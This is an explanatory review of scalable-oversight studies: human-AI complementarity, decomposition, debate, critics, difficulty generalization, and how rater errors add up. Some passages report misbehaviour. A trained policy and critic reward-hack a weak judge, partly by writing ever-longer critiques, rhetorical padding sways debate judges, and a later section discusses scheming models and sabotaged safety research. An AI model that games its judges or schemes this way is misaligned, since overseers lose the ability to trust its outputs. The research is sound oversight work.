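*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways people could improve on a model that usually outperforms them. More than 420 people without special expertise and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and signs of deception. On the eight tests in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time.

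The researchers first used people's answers only when the model's confidence was low. The best version of this rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence was little help in finding those items because it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

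Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each, on the items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy on 122 such items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The model alone was right on 37.7% of these items, so people with its help did barely better than if they had always copied its answer.

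Xu and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, and note that participants favored the first suggestion even when the second was correct. That is plausible, but going by the reported p-values, the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. The help also didn't make people good at catching errors, but they did no worse than before when the model was wrong.

People contributed more in an earlier fact-checking experiment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini that more careful raters had already labeled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of ordinary raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the raters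 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The approach worked here because the checker was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was low.

When Jain and colleagues showed raters the checker's search results and quotations but not its verdict, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters improved when the checker was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Also showing them the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority vote among raters who saw only the evidence.

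The benefit didn't last. In a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer can't assume that a form of help that worked in one test will still work after the raters or the model improve.

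### Splitting the question

Xu and colleagues also tested decomposition. GPT-5-mini split each low-confidence question into an average of about nine parts, answered them, passed the parts it was less than 80% sure of to people, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy was 10 points higher than that of unaided people on factual questions that required a web search and 25 points higher on questions about long passages, but almost 42 points lower on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on only a handful of items.

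The 25-point gain is weak evidence for human judgment, because the model passed only 0.5% of those questions' parts to people. Most of the gain must have come from the model's own answers, unless participants overrode many of them, which the interface allowed. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether participants could see the model's answers, so it isn't clear how independent their judgments were.

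Splitting the questions made no difference on the three deception tests. The model had to help people decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, but it wrote questions about the topic of the conversation instead. For a conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening advice and none about what the AI was trying to do. People could have judged every part correctly and still missed the deception. A supervisor who lets the model divide the task therefore trusts it with the most important judgment, which is what the raters should look for.

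Another option is to divide the work by specialty. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines partial labels from several experts on tasks beyond any one of them. A specialist who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and enough of these exclusions make it possible to estimate a model's error rate without knowing any right answers. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong options at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will pick the excluded option a third of the time. If it picks the excluded option on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30%.

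This estimate depends heavily on the specialists' accuracy. If they mistakenly exclude the right answer on 5% of questions, a perfect model will pick an excluded option on 5% of them and appear to be wrong on 15%.

### Debates judged by people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

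The rise is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below chance, so even a useless debate that left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Another group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, but that gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Together, the results suggest that debate helped only modestly.

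Voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' choices after the debates and gave confident people more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 62% when participants discussed the debate instead.

Presentation can still sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical tricks such as padding and jargon moved their verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

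Two experiments with shorter exchanges found no overall benefit. In the fact-checking study, raters who saw one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" did no better than raters with no help, and may have ignored both. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right. Each person answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly. After questioning the model, participants were right 71% of the time, up from 55%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers.

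Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The arguments might still be worthwhile for a supervisor whose main job is to catch errors, although the researchers found this benefit in an unplanned analysis.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 sandwiching experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Many may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That works only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

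### What a critic adds

Most of a debate's benefit may come from its first objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used weaker models to judge stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of models, the judges classified solutions better with the critic than with the proposer alone. Their rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairings, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

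In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objection as one opinion among others instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it has more knowledge than the judge and the judge verifies its claims. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and none of the judges were people, but verifying a critic's claims is hard for human raters too. A rater can run an input that the critic says will make a program fail, but if the critic objects that a research plan asks the wrong question, she may only be able to decide whom to believe.

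*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for testing oversight methods, cites an earlier finding that model-written critiques helped people identify about 50% more flaws in summaries. But model critics can also invent problems, so a longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate verdict.

People can also critique a model's answers themselves, and then judge the model's critiques of those answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a test on mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination. A model answered 46.1% of them correctly, and people answering on their own did worse. People who critiqued the model's answers reached 53.1%, and those who judged its critiques reached 56.3%. This supports the idea that judging can be easier than answering, even when the model is better at mathematics than the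 people judging it, though people were still wrong on more than 40% of the questions.

Critics may matter more during training, when a policy has many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model replacing human raters as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

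In another version, the policy also learned to play a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the version without a critic. This stability is more valuable than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

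Without a length limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also stop the critic from explaining complicated faults, which are the ones a weak judge most needs explained.

Methods that use critiques can still depend on somebody knowing the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model on a weaker model's comments, but keeps a comment only if it leads the strong model to a correct answer. A developer can't apply that filter to questions whose answers nobody knows.

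### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers disagree about how far training on easy cases carries over to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two outputs' scores. They then sorted each dataset's questions into ten difficulty levels, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighboring levels and less well as the gap widened. When the gap was large, a model sometimes did worse than it had before training.

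Kordi and colleagues list earlier studies with differing results. One found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, while another got the best results by training on the hardest examples. A third found that reward models trained on easy tasks could generalize to harder ones even when models trained to answer the questions did not. That would help oversight, which depends on judging answers well.

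The gap that matters for supervision is between cases people can label and cases they can't. Kordi and colleagues instead measured how hard questions were for models, which had little to do with human measures such as school grade or question length. The questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models, which would make human labels more useful than the results suggest. Kordi and colleagues also trained every model on correct answers, so their experiments can't show whether a model trained on human approval would keep giving correct answers where people can no longer recognize them.

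### When the pieces need judgment too

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that existing methods are ready for one of the most important uses that developers have in mind. Some developers hope that AI agents will research whether the next, more capable system is safe. The agents and their human colleagues would estimate how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Their argument has four main premises:

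1. Splitting the research into pieces leaves some questions that are matters of judgment, on which experts disagree.
2. Human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, so training agents on human approval teaches them people's mistakes.
3. Errors in different pieces are correlated, so people who treat the pieces as independent will be overconfident.
4. Nobody can safely learn from failure, because the first sign of a mistake may be the release of a dangerous system.

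Evidence from other fields supports the claim that splitting up a task does not remove the need for judgment. Physicians still disagreed when they applied HealthBench's narrow criteria, and the British and Irish pathologists disagreed over a single yes-or-no question. In safety research, Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately altered model reveals about a different system. They do not measure how often experts disagree about such questions, so the size of the problem is unknown.

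Disagreement alone doesn't show that human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. This example shows that experts can share a mistake, but not how often they do. Training is a better reason for concern, because agents rewarded for research that looks right will mostly make errors that reviewers miss.

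The claim about correlated errors is the best supported. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong. The same problem made nine AI judges worth only about two independent ones, and it could be worse if copies of one model write all the papers. Developers can reduce it by asking for evidence from different methods, but someone must still judge whether those methods share a hidden assumption.

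Safe feedback is harder to get on the final estimate than on the pieces. Agents can predict the results of an experiment, and researchers can run it to check the predictions. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest testing oversight on research projects completed after a model's training data ends, and on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Both tests could help people learn where their judgment fails, but people still couldn't check their final verdict on a system more capable than any they had tested.

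Bowkis and colleagues accept a good reply to the argument, which is that splitting up a task is useful as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. A rater doesn't have to be perfect on each piece to do better than she would by judging everything at once. But when a conclusion depends on many of them, the pieces have to be much easier to judge than the whole.

### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion holds only if a rater gets 20 separate judgments right, and she is right 95% of the time on each. If her errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

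0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If she could judge the whole conclusion correctly 70% of the time, splitting it would make her less accurate. To match 70%, she would need to judge 98.2% of the pieces correctly.

Redundancy can help a great deal. If three independent raters judge each piece and the majority decides, the pieces are right 99.3% of the time and all 20 are right 86% of the time. But suppose that each rater is still right 95% of the time, and that 3% of pieces fool everyone. Extra raters then correct only the remaining errors:

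| Raters per piece | All 20 right if errors are independent | All 20 right if 3% of pieces fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 53% |
| 5 | 98% | 54% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 54% |

Correlation between one rater's errors on different pieces has the opposite effect. If all her errors came from a single misunderstanding, she would get all 20 pieces right 95% of the time and all 20 wrong the other 5%. This raises her chance of a perfect result, but when she fails, her answers will be consistent with one another and none will stand out as wrong.

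Suppose the pieces are steps in a proof, and the rater rejects the proof if any step looks wrong. She would accept a valid proof 36% of the time, but a proof with one bad step only 2% of the time, so the 36% doesn't mean that she would approve bad work 64% of the time. Because this rule rejects most valid proofs, the developer may be tempted to relax it. If the rater can overlook one suspicious step, she will accept 74% of valid proofs, but also 40% of those with one bad step.

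Debate and critique are meant to avoid this by directing the rater to a single disputed step, so that she needs to make one correct judgment instead of 20. If the critic always challenges one step, she will accept a valid proof 95% of the time. But if the critic finds the bad step in only 80% of invalid proofs and challenges a sound one in the rest, she will reject just 77% of them. She is still as accurate on each step as before, and most of the invalid proofs she accepts are ones where the critic missed the bad step.

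Safety assessments often combine several checks that could each reveal the same problem. Suppose a system is dangerous and each of three checks has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they fail in the same cases because they rely on the same mistaken assumption, all three will miss it 10% of the time, which is no better than a single check.
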